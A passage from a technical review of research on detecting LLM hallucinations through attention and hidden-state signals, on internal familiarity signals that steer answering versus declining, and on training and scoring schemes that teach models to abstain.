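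Choosing with hidden-state detectors also involves sampling eight candidates, so it helps separate the effect of the lookback score from the effect of sampling. On XSum, these detectors left accuracy between 47.5% and 48.9%, so the gain there came from the lookback score and not from the sampling. On questions, they reached 73.0% to 73.9%, which suggests that the lookback score added little. A text classifier that checks whether a source supports a statement did as well as the lookback detector on both tasks, but it was trained on about 731,000 examples.

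When all eight candidates are wrong, the procedure has no rule for stopping and keeps the best one. Sampling also slows generation, and about 41% of the XSum summaries still contained errors.

### Hidden states and repeated sampling

In *Logical Consistency as a Bridge*, Mi, Sheng and colleagues (2026) compared methods for detecting false answers to factual questions. They adapted the lookback ratio to measure attention to the system prompt, the question, the text that introduces the answer, and the answer itself. For a sampling method, they used SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with 15 other answers to the same question. The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong answers, over four datasets.

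| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen-2.5-32B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.739 | 0.728 | 0.749 | 0.739 |
| Lookback ratios | 0.720 | 0.704 | 0.750 | 0.724 |
| Repeated sampling | 0.701 | 0.666 | 0.685 | 0.661 |
| Asking the model whether it was right | 0.612 | 0.661 | 0.694 | 0.473 |

When the training and test data came from the same dataset, attention did almost as well as hidden states, and both beat repeated sampling. Mi and colleagues also trained detectors for Llama-3.1-8B on three datasets and tested them on the fourth. The average fell to 0.658 for hidden states and 0.670 for lookback ratios, both below the 0.701 for repeated sampling, which needs no training apart from choosing a threshold. That comparison favours sampling somewhat, because Mi and colleagues chose its threshold on each dataset. Sampling also requires 15 extra answers per question.

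### Attention sinks inside the detectors

Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, argue that several attention detectors partly measure attention sinks, so these detectors may work for a different reason than their designers intended. The paper defines a token's sink score as the average attention it receives from later positions. Its detector, SinkProbe, keeps the few highest scores in each head, whichever tokens they belong to, and feeds them to a linear classifier.

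SinkProbe had the highest AUROC in 23 of 28 model-dataset pairs, but the other methods tested were also attention-based detectors, and most margins were tiny. For Llama-3.1-8B on NQ-Open, it scored 0.789 against 0.787 for the runner-up, with a standard deviation of 0.026 across test splits.

One older detector uses eigenvalues, which summarize how attention connects the tokens. Binkowski and colleagues show that each eigenvalue equals a token's sink score minus the attention the token gives itself. The lookback ratio, used by another older detector, is less directly related to sink scores. A head's weights sum to one, so a sink in the supplied text leaves less attention for the output and raises the ratio, while a sink in the output lowers it.

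In the earlier example, suppose that 0.5 of the 0.6 attention on the supplied text goes to its first token, a sink with almost no content. The ratio is still 0.13, but without that token C would be about 0.0005 and the ratio only 0.02. Binkowski and colleagues point out that concentrated attention on the prompt doesn't ensure that the model uses the prompt.

The strongest sink in each head was almost always in the prompt, but weaker ones often appeared in the answer, especially in mathematics problems. Detection improved markedly when SinkProbe kept two to five scores per head, so scores from tokens other than the first also help detection.

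Binkowski and colleagues also argue that the useful sinks are those with long value vectors, which add substantially to the residual stream. Their evidence is that the classifier relied most on the middle layers, where the length of the heads' outputs also differed most between right and wrong answers. This pattern doesn't hold in some layers, and it doesn't show that these sinks cause errors.

### Carrying a detector to a new model

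A detector that relies on particular heads is hard to transfer to a new model because heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily. Swapping two heads, along with the matching parts of the output matrix, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) compared the lookback ratios of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B for the same hallucinated token. Both models have 32 layers of 32 heads, but the correlation between the ratios of heads in the same position was only 0.04.

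Bar-Shalom and colleagues' detector, LEMON, treats tokens as points in a network and attention weights as the links between them. It also uses the probability that the model gave each token it generated. By design, reordering the heads within a layer can't change LEMON's score. They trained it on five models and tested it on a sixth, repeating this until each of the six had been the test model.

| Detector | Average AUROC on the unseen model |
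|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.514 |
| Lookback ratios | 0.515 |
| Lookback ratios after matching heads between models | 0.571 |
| Token probability alone | 0.598 |
| LEMON without token probabilities | 0.656 |
| LEMON | 0.694 |

The failure of hidden states is unsurprising, since their entries also have no shared meaning across models. LEMON's score is much better than chance but modest. Across ten more model-dataset combinations, drawn from two new datasets, it averaged 0.677, while token probability averaged 0.538.

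Detectors transfer more easily between related models. Chuang and colleagues fitted a linear map from the heads of LLaMA-2-13B to those of the 7B version, using both models' lookback ratios on the same text. The 7B detector then reached an AUROC of 0.806 when applied to the larger model on question answering, compared with 0.933 for a detector trained directly on that model.

Matching the heads may not be enough, because the attention pattern that accompanies errors can differ between models. Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, found that Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B spread their attention more widely when they answered wrongly, but Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B did not. During wrong answers from Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, positions attended more to themselves, particularly in later layers, while in most Llama and Mistral heads they tended to attend less to themselves.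 A detector that treats high self-attention as a sign of error could therefore rank answers from another model in the wrong order.

LEMON can score each token as soon as the model generates it. Bar-Shalom and colleagues used these scores to stop generation once a hallucination became likely, and showed the user only the text before that point. Coverage is the share of text the user sees, and risk is the hallucination rate within it. LEMON's average area under the risk-coverage curve was 8.9, compared with 12.3 when they used token probability to decide where to stop (lower is better). Monitoring added 6% to 8% to the running time of Llama-2-13B, depending on the version of LEMON.

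### Reading another model's answer

*FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues, 2026) addresses the large amount of memory needed to read attention weights. For a layer with 32 heads, the full table of weights takes about a gigabyte at 4,000 tokens. FlashAttention avoids storing this table by processing the tokens in blocks and keeping a running total of the exponentiated scores. Keeping a second running total for the supplied text alone is enough to calculate that text's share of attention. For instance, if the exponentiated scores are 4 and 1 for the supplied text and 3 and 2 for the output, the supplied text accounts for 5 of the total of 10, or half of the attention.

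Sink scores require a second pass because they combine weights from many positions, and each position's total is known only after the first pass. Computing the statistics for five published detectors increased Qwen3-8B's running time by 16% at 2,000 tokens and 1.4% at 35,000.

Volodichev and colleagues then used four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to check answers that other models had written. The checking model reads the source, the question and the finished answer, and a linear classifier uses the model's internal signals to predict whether the source supports the answer. Across the 12 pairings of the four models with three datasets, attention features significantly improved F1 in six and never significantly lowered it. The table shows which additions helped.

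| Attention features added | Signals already in use | Pairings with a significant gain | Size of those gains in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven cheap statistics | Token predictions | All four models on RAGTruth | 0.074 to 0.126 |
| Seven cheap statistics | Hidden states | Two models on RAGTruth | 0.043 and 0.080 |
| Seven cheap statistics | Hidden states and token predictions | None | – |
| Largest sink scores | Hidden states | Two models on HaluBench | 0.035 and 0.050 |

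Four of the six pairings are on RAGTruth and two are on HaluBench. Attention improved on hidden states in only four of the 12, and no single type of attention feature helped on both datasets. Attention showed no significant gain on the third dataset, TRIVIA+, but the test sets were small enough to hide a modest one.

Still, the classifiers performed well. One that used sink scores and hidden states from the 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.776 on HaluBench, compared with 0.755 for the best of nine models that were simply asked for a verdict.

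### New datasets and prompt formats

Volodichev and colleagues also tested whether published detectors transfer between the six sources that make up HaluBench. Their variant of Lookback Lens averages the ratios of at most ten heads. When they moved it to other sources, its AUROC fell by 0.15 to 0.51, no better than guessing. The original uses all heads and might do better.

INTRYGUE, a detector based partly on induction heads, kept nearly all of its average performance in the same test. But it scored between 0.38 and 0.41 on DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset, whichever source it was tuned on. Scores that far below 0.5 mean it tended to rank supported answers as more suspicious than unsupported ones.

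Some detectors may score well because of superficial differences between supported and unsupported answers. In the original HaluEval data, supported answers are mostly short names and hallucinated ones are long sentences, so counting words gives an AUROC of 0.970 without any model. Attention detectors are especially prone to this problem because quantities such as the lookback ratio change with the length of the answer. Volodichev and colleagues removed the length difference before their own tests.

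The prompt format can shift them as well. If a company adds 200 tokens of standard instructions to the prompt in the earlier example, and the head does not attend to them, C falls from 0.003 to 0.0015 and the ratio from 0.13 to 0.07. The head attends to the document as before, but a threshold chosen for the old prompt may now flag the answer. These experiments varied models and datasets but did not isolate the effect of the prompt format, so it is unclear how often this happens in practice.

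Another approach is to change something and measure the model's response. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) trains detectors on how hidden states shift after such changes, using attention weights as a screening step that takes little compute. Across three models, detectors trained on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, scored 0.90 to 0.96 on TriviaQA and 0.71 to 0.85 on DROP. Scores were much lower on DROP, a very different task, but the signal was still related to unsupported answers in the same direction.

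### Predicting an error and explaining it

A detector can work well without explaining what caused an error, and the checking models of Volodichev and colleagues are the clearest example. These models did not write the answers, so their attention can't have caused the mistakes. It may reflect a mismatch between source and answer that any careful reader would notice.

Even when the weights come from the model that wrote the answer, the error may cause the low attention to the source, rather than result from it. Suppose a model invents a name. Nothing in the source matches it, so the model's copying heads have nothing useful to attend to there while it writes the rest of the name, and the lookback ratio would fall. A detector that scores the whole passage would work equally well whether the low attention caused the error or resulted from it.

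Researchers also explain successful detectors in conflicting ways. Binkowski and colleagues interpret hallucination as a shift from attention spread across the input to attention concentrated on a few tokens. Both groups tested Llama-3.1-8B, but Jalilifard and colleagues found that its attention was more spread out during wrong answers. Both could be right, since a few heads can concentrate their attention while the average head spreads it, but neither detector's accuracy shows which change matters.

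Binkowski and colleagues suggest testing this by altering the sinks and checking whether the model makes fewer errors. It could well make just as many, since reducing the attention associated with errors rarely helped in Nguyen and Salim's experiment on false claims.

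## Familiarity signals that decide between answering and declining

Attention detectors such as Lookback Lens score text that the model has already written. An answer gate, a rule that decides whether a system answers, looks something up or abstains, uses less compute if it can act before the model writes its first word. The most direct signal for this is how familiar the model is with the name in the question. Researchers have made models switch between answering and declining by changing this signal inside them, so the evidence is causal as well as correlational.

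### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, which split the residual stream into features, to look for features that were active at the last token of known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse.

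The researchers scored each feature by the difference between the share of known names and the share of unknown names on which it was active. A feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. To find features that work for any kind of name, they took each feature's lowest score across players, films, cities and songs, and chose the features for which this was highest. These were in the middle layers. One is active on the known names "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", a Beatles song, and another on the unknown names "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

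To test whether the features affect declining, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-name direction to the residual stream made the model decline almost every time, while adding the known-name direction made it decline slightly less often. The model declined far less often when they altered every matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along the unknown-name direction. This second experiment is better evidence of how the model normally works, because the vectors added in the first were about twice as long as the residual stream vector. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

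The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before chat training. Chat training therefore seems to have taught the model to decline using a signal it already had.

The features also affect attention. Some heads in the upper layers that fetch facts from the position of a name attended less to unknown names. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-name direction at a famous name, these heads attended to it less, and the known-name direction had the opposite effect. Low attention to a name can therefore result from the model not recognising it. The experiments don't test whether the loss of attention causes the model to decline.

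Asking the model whether it knew a name was less reliable than reading its features. On prompts such as "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown?", the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names.

### A default to decline, and how it misfires

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they gave the model an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, and asked which sport he plays, it apologized and declined to answer. They traced the refusal to a group of "can't answer" features that seem to activate by default whenever a user asks the chat model a question. A question about Michael Jordan activates other features, for familiar names and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" features, allowing the model to answer "basketball".

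Strengthening the known-answer features in the question about Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport. Weakening them in the question about Jordan sometimes made its answer hesitant. But strengthening the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make it decline the question about Jordan. Most effects also required changes much larger than the features' natural activity. The circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

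One example suggests how an invented answer can arise. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which other people wrote. Some of the features for familiar names and known answers were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined. It also declined, without any intervention, when asked about a less famous researcher, Josh Batson. Karpathy's name apparently activated the familiarity features, which weakened the default to decline, and the model then produced a plausible guess.

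### The name, the fact and the document

A model can recognise a name without knowing the fact in question, and it can know a great deal about a subject that the supplied document doesn't cover. A gate that reads only name familiarity would handle these cases differently:

| What is missing | Example | What the gate would do |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with the name | The sport Michael Batkin plays | Decline, correctly |
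| Knowledge of the fact | A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Answer, wrongly |
| Support in the supplied text | Michael Jordan's height, according to a document that doesn't mention it | Answer, wrongly |

Whether the model knows the fact seems harder to detect. Ferrando and colleagues looked for features that predict whether a small Gemma chat model's answer will be right, using only questions it did answer. The best feature reached an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it is active on statements that something is undisclosed or still under investigation.

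*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) also treats the correctness of an answer and the answerability of a question as separate properties. One test changed only the entity in each question, so a detector couldn't rely on phrasing. On questions about capitals, a detector that read Gemma 2 2B's internal features identified the unknown cases with an AUROC of 0.978, compared with 0.552 for uncertainty in the model's output. The internal detector still reached 0.96 on a subset where an estimate of the entity's prominence identified unknown cases no better than chance. Both tests were small, with 59 groups of questions in the first and 30 in the second.

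Questions can also be unanswerable for everyone, or too vague to answer. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work that traced ambiguity to very few neurons. Changing those neurons could make a model ask for clarification instead of answering. According to *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), detectors transfer well between datasets where questions are unanswerable for the same reason, but whether models represent the different reasons separately is unresolved.

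### Polish names, from famous to invented

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) introduces a dataset of 1,440 Polish names to test whether familiarity is a matter of degree. The dataset covers athletes, writers, musicians and cities. Each group has 300 real names, 30 from each tenth of the range of Polish Wikipedia page views, and 60 invented names that follow Polish word formation and have about as many tokens as the real ones.

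The twelve models belong to four families. Bielik is a Polish model, PLLuM consists of existing models trained further on Polish text, and Gemma-4 and Qwen3 are multilingual. Each model received a short question, such as the Polish for "Who is …? Answer in one sentence." A probe then read the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote anything.

The table shows results for the largest model in each family. The AUROC measures how well the probe separates real names from invented ones, on 320 names held out of its training. The next column gives the rank correlation between the probe's score and page views among real names. The last two columns show how often the model declined when it was asked each question five times.

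| Model | AUROC | Correlation with page views | Declined, real names | Declined, invented names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 0.934 | 0.57 | 0 of 1,200 | 0 of 400 |
| PLLuM-12B | 0.903 | 0.28 | 0 of 1,200 | 0 of 400 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.871 | 0.09 | 533 of 1,200 | 246 of 400 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.859 | 0.11 | 0 of 1,200 | 0 of 400 |

The most important result is in the last two columns. A probe could read the signal in all four models, but three of them never declined, even when asked about people who don't exist. These three models lack a policy for acting on the signal. For example, Qwen3-14B was right only about 16% of the time on the most-viewed names and still answered every question.

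Gemma's policy for declining is crude. It declined 52% to 64% of the time when asked about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of the time when asked about real cities. Brzezinka interprets this difference as caution about biographies rather than a pure test of knowledge.

Some of the probe's success may come from how the names are spelled. A classifier given only letter sequences reached an AUROC of up to 0.786, so the invented names look slightly unusual despite the matching.

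Familiarity increased with page views mainly in the models with extra Polish training. That training raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in the larger PLLuM model compared and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the smaller one. In Qwen3, going from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters raised it only from 0.08 to 0.11. Four model families are too few to settle whether training data matters more than size, but comparing PLLuM with its own base models gives fairly good evidence that the data matters.

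Brzezinka also trained probes on Polish questions and tested them on English questions about the same Polish names, and vice versa. In six Bielik and Gemma models, the probes kept 96% to 101% of their AUROC for separating famous names from invented ones. When the test names were also new to the probes, Bielik's probes kept 98% to 100%, but Gemma's kept only 74% to 93%.

### Steering Gemma's decision to decline

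Gemma-4-12B was the only model whose declining Brzezinka could try to change. This experiment used an older set of athletes, with 42 well-known, 42 obscure and 42 invented names. The familiarity direction d is the average residual-stream vector for the well-known names minus the average for all the others, at layer 30, scaled to a length of 1. During generation, Brzezinka changed each vector h at that layer to

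h′ = h + α × rms(h) × d

where rms(h) is the typical size of an entry in h, and α sets the strength. The vectors have 3,840 entries, so an α of 8 adds a vector 13% as long as h, and an α of −24 subtracts one 39% as long.

| Names | Declined, no steering | Declined, α = 8 | Declined, α = −24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known | 0.24 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Obscure | 0.81 | 0.00 | not reported |
| Invented | 0.64 | 0.00 | not reported |

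The combined figure for obscure and invented names fell from 0.73 to 0.00. Gemma then wrote fluent biographies of people it had no information about, including people who don't exist.

As a control, Brzezinka added random directions of the same length. They never made the model decline, but they damaged its text. At the strength where familiarity steering made the model decline every time, the random directions broke every output, while no output from familiarity steering failed the same checks for broken text. This rules out the possibility that any large added vector makes Gemma decline. It is weaker evidence that the familiarity direction in particular causes declining, because the model couldn't have declined coherently once the random directions had broken its Polish.

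The estimates are also rough because each condition had only 42 names. Without steering, the true rate of declining for well-known athletes could be anywhere from 14% to 39%. Brzezinka computed the direction from the same names he tested. A direction computed from some of the names separated the others equally well, but he did not repeat the steering with such a direction. He also steered at every position, including those in the answer as Gemma generated it. The experiment therefore shows that the direction can control declining, but it does not show that Gemma's processing of the question normally controls declining through this direction.

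A signal's correlation with a model's output is a poor guide to whether it controls that output. Among obscure and invented names, the familiarity score barely predicted which ones Gemma would decline (an AUROC of about 0.6), yet steering changed its response to all of them. Nguyen and Salim found the opposite with false claims, where attention correlated with errors but rarely controlled them.

Declining also has a later stage, at layer 44, where a second direction separates unfamiliar names that Gemma declined from those it answered. Pushing against this direction reduced declining on unfamiliar names from 0.73 to 0.36, but pushing along it had little effect. The direction had no effect on well-known names.

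### Why a model answers despite the signal

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined how a model can carry evidence that a question is unanswerable and still answer. Just before the model writes its first word, they compared two logits:

Δ = (highest logit of a token that begins an answer) − (highest logit of a token that begins an abstention)

If Δ is positive, the model leans towards answering. The sign of Δ matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. The tests ran ten models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on questions without a definite answer, questions about texts that lack the answer, and multi-step questions with a supporting document removed.

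Δ separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models had relevant information. Yet Δ was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, and the share ranged from 11% to 41% across models.

The researchers then put a learned multiplier on every attention head and feed-forward network to find which ones affect Δ. In a typical model, about 5% of these components were relevant. Those that promote answering were concentrated in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining mostly acted in later layers, and their effect was often too small to reverse the tendency to answer.

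Amplifying the abstaining components by up to three times reduced unsupported answers from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised unnecessary abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%, so it mostly traded one error for the other. A small network given each component's contribution separately correctly predicted whether to answer in 81.4% of cases, compared with 69.2% for the sign of Δ, and cut unnecessary abstentions to 12.7%. The same kind of network given randomly chosen components was correct in about 69% of cases. The separate contributions therefore contain useful information that is partly lost when the model adds them up.

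The labels for the components are too simple, though. Removing the components labelled as favouring answering switched 31.7% of cases from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way, when it should have made abstaining more common.

Models that reason in writing before they answer have a similar gap. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), Qwen3-Thinking detected missing information in 77.8% of under-specified questions but abstained on only 63.6%, even after extra training.

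### Deciding before or after the answer

If the model has no policy of its own, an outside gate can supply one. Brzezinka compared the familiarity probe with semantic entropy, which requires the model to answer the question several times. Another program groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of answers in each group. If five answers all mean the same thing, H is 0. If they split three to two, H is 0.67, and if all five differ, it is 1.61. A high H suggests the model is guessing, but a model that repeats the same wrong answer scores 0.

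Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers fairly consistently (AUROC 0.76 to 0.81 on all four models), but it was much worse at telling real names from invented ones (0.48 to 0.75). Nguyen and colleagues likewise found it weak at detecting unanswerable questions, with averages between 0.42 and 0.60 depending on the model. Semantic entropy measures whether answers are stable, which is closer to knowledge of a fact than to familiarity with a name.

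The next table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve for each gate, where lower is better. The first row is the error rate when the system answers everything, which is also a random gate's average score.

| Gate | Bielik-11B | PLLuM-12B | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-4-12B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.841 | 0.922 | 0.978 | 0.600 | 0.835 |
| Familiarity probe, before answering | 0.701 | 0.852 | 0.923 | 0.712 | 0.797 |
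| Semantic entropy, after five answers | 0.697 | 0.811 | 0.944 | 0.381 | 0.708 |

Nearly all of semantic entropy's clear average lead comes from Gemma, where the labels are unreliable. Brzezinka used another language model to judge the answers, and it often marked a response as correct when Gemma had declined. He puts the share at about 88%, although a later count in the same paper gives 327 of 543, or 60%. Gemma mostly declined on unfamiliar names, so the judge counted many of those responses as successes. This made the probe, which treats unfamiliar names as risky, look worse than no gate at all. Semantic entropy probably benefited from the same mistake, because five similar refusals have one meaning and therefore an entropy of 0.

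Gemma was wrong on 90% of the questions it answered, and no gate separated its right answers from its wrong ones well. Excluding Gemma, the averages are 0.825 for the probe and 0.817 for semantic entropy, compared with 0.914 for no gate. On these averages, the probe does almost as well with one pass through the prompt as semantic entropy does with five full answers, and it can send a question to a search engine before the model writes anything. Neither gate makes these models reliable on obscure Polish names.

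It is also unclear how much the probe adds to looking up a name's popularity. Its score helped predict errors by Bielik and Qwen3 even after Brzezinka controlled for page views. He also writes that the probe beats a gate based on page views alone for Bielik, but the areas he gives, 0.662 for the probe and 0.606 for page views, would favour page views if lower is better.

### Reading support for an answer in the same pass

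When a system answers from a document, familiarity with the name is the wrong signal. Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Pass Once*, instead compute a direction for whether a text contains the answer:

d = (average h when the text contains the answer) − (average h when it does not)

The vector h is the residual stream at the end of the prompt, in a middle layer. The system scores a new question by the dot product of d and h, and abstains if the score falls below a threshold. With Qwen2.5-7B on four question-answering datasets, this method correctly judged whether the text was sufficient in 82.5% of cases, compared with 71.3% when the model was asked directly.

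A direction computed on one dataset scored 80.2% on the others. Training the model's weights to make the same judgement gave 91.2% on the training dataset but only 68.9% on the others. The direction needed no labels from a new dataset, but the researchers set its threshold at the median score. That threshold works because exactly half of their questions were unanswerable, and a company would not usually know that share in advance.

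The full system, YOPO, also tries to improve the answers. A small network edits the residual stream while the model reads the prompt. These edits disturb the direction's score, so a second network estimates what the unedited vector would have been, and the direction scores that estimate instead. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the edits lowered the direction's AUROC on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, from 0.836 to 0.782, and using the estimate raised it to 0.811.

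The table shows the percentage of questions that each model handled correctly, by answering or abstaining, without YOPO and then with it.

| Dataset | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 59.1 → 70.0 | 67.2 → 75.9 | 82.6 → 83.5 |
| RepLiQA | 43.9 → 78.8 | 60.2 → 84.2 | 62.2 → 84.9 |
| MuSiQue, curated | 56.0 → 65.4 | 58.5 → 68.2 | 62.5 → 72.1 |
| MuSiQue, full | 41.0 → 42.3 | 48.3 → 46.7 | 50.8 → 50.4 |

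The gain on SQuAD 2.0 almost disappears at 7 billion parameters, and on the full MuSiQue set it becomes a small loss at 3 and 7 billion. On RepLiQA, the gain is still more than 22 points at the largest size. The gains vary more between the four datasets than between the three model sizes, so a result on one dataset poorly predicts the result on another.

These figures also combine the effects of better answers and better abstention. Training the editing network only on answerable questions from the same dataset improved the model's answers but made it less likely to abstain by itself. The unmodified model earned much of its score on the full MuSiQue set by abstaining, and YOPO didn't fully replace those abstentions.

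A test on αNLI, where the model chooses the more plausible of two explanations, measured the editing network and the abstention direction separately. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 62.8% unmodified, 66.8% with the editing network alone, 82.8% with the abstention direction alone and 85.8% with both, so most of the gain came from abstaining. But the researchers had made these items unanswerable by replacing the relevant sentences with unrelated text, and the replacement could already be detected from a direction at layer 11. They think layer 11 is too early for the model to have determined whether the information was sufficient, so the direction may partly be responding to text that doesn't belong.

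## Training a model to say it does not know

An outside gate can withhold answers from a model that never declines to answer on its own, such as Qwen3-14B in Brzezinka's experiment. The alternative is to train the model itself to abstain. Ordinary training does this poorly, partly because of how developers score models.

### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

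Kalai and colleagues trace such answers to two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a body of text. Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. They prove a lower bound on the resulting errors. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

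Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" when asked about these facts, but developers also want high scores on benchmarks. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when it is uncertain.

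Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but "I don't know" may still score lower under its rubric than a fair answer that contains a falsehood. They conclude that adding more tests for hallucination won't help much while the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses.

### When an answer is worth the risk

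The obvious remedy is to take points off for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −L. If the model has a probability p of being right, its average score for answering is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p(1 + L) − L

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which means

p > L / (1 + L)

With L = 1, the model should answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With L = 3, the threshold is 75%. The table shows the average score for answering at three levels of p.

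| Chance of being right | No penalty | L = 1 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.4 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, the expected score for guessing is always positive, so guessing is always better than abstaining. A model that is 60% sure should answer when the penalty, L, is 1 and abstain when L is 3.

Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to adopt such penalties and to state the threshold in the instructions for each question. For a threshold t, the penalty is t/(1 − t), or 1 for 50% and 9 for 90%. (They list a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3.) Some school examinations have long penalized wrong answers, including earlier versions of the American SAT.

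### Other reasons why models guess

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to training on human preferences as another source of the incentive. People rate pairs of answers and often prefer the confident, fluent one, so a model trained on those ratings gets a higher reward for a plausible invention than for admitting ignorance. Changing the benchmarks would therefore leave part of the incentive in place.

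*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) also cites a more pessimistic account than these two, a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that even if a model can't answer every question correctly, it can always say "I don't know". For example, a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and abstains on everything else would never hallucinate.

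It is also unclear whether models respond to a stated penalty for errors. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested 11 leading models of the time on school mathematics, medical questions and graduate-level science. They told the models that they could abstain and would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for each error. Whatever the penalty, the models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. With a penalty of 100, they would have scored far better by never answering.

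This result shows that instructions alone were not enough for these models. Mohamadi and colleagues suspect the cause is training with right-or-wrong rewards, because other researchers have found that it can make models abstain less. The result doesn't refute the proposal, since Kalai and colleagues expect new scoring rules to change what developers train for.

### Teaching abstention with examples

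Early methods taught models to abstain by showing them examples. *R-Tuning* (2023) first tests the model on the training questions, then trains it to give the correct answer followed by "I am sure" if it was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong. A system can treat "unsure" as an abstention. A variant that refuses outright declined a very high share of unanswerable questions, while ordinary fine-tuned models rarely declined. The labels may become inaccurate, because they describe the model before training and training may change what it knows.

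In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated which fine-tuning examples most affect whether a model abstains, then replaced the answers in the most influential ones (2.5% of the data) with abstentions. All four models they tested, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, then abstained on more unanswerable questions. Rewriting the same share of randomly chosen examples had a smaller effect, and deleting the influential examples or counting them twice had no consistent effect. Their main measure is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains, so a model that never answered anything would get a perfect score.

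### Teaching abstention with rewards

Newer methods use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to each question and training makes the better ones more likely. *TruthRL* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, which is the threshold rule with L = 1. Its training algorithm, GRPO, compares each response's reward with the average reward of the responses to the same question.

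Suppose the model writes two responses to a question, an abstention and a false answer. If the reward only separates right from wrong, both get the same reward, so neither is better than average and the model learns nothing from them. TruthRL gives the abstention 0 and the false answer −1. The average is then −0.5, which puts the abstention 0.5 above it and the false answer 0.5 below, so training favours the abstention.

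Mohamadi and colleagues call their version Reinforced Hesitation and vary the penalty L. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the solver must work out which characters always tell the truth and which always lie. A model trained without a penalty answered everything and got 84% right. Models trained with L = 1 or 2 abstained on 15% to 30% of the puzzles and got 95% to 99% of the rest right. Models trained with moderate penalties abstained on 60% to 95% of the harder puzzles but only 5% to 10% of the easier ones.

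The improvement looks smaller if we count all the puzzles. With L = 1, the model solved 77.5% of them, compared with 84% for the model that always answered, but it avoided most of the errors.

They also trained a model with 4 billion parameters on competition mathematics. The table shows what it did with every 100 problems.

| Penalty in training | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6 | almost none | 11.4 |
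| 1 | 87.6 | about 6 | 6.25 |
| 10 | about 63 | 34.4 | 2.75 |

A penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors and reduced correct answers by one in 100 problems. A penalty of 10 removed most of the remaining errors but also eliminated about 25 more correct answers, roughly seven for each error it prevented. That tradeoff is worthwhile if an error does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good, but not for most homework questions.

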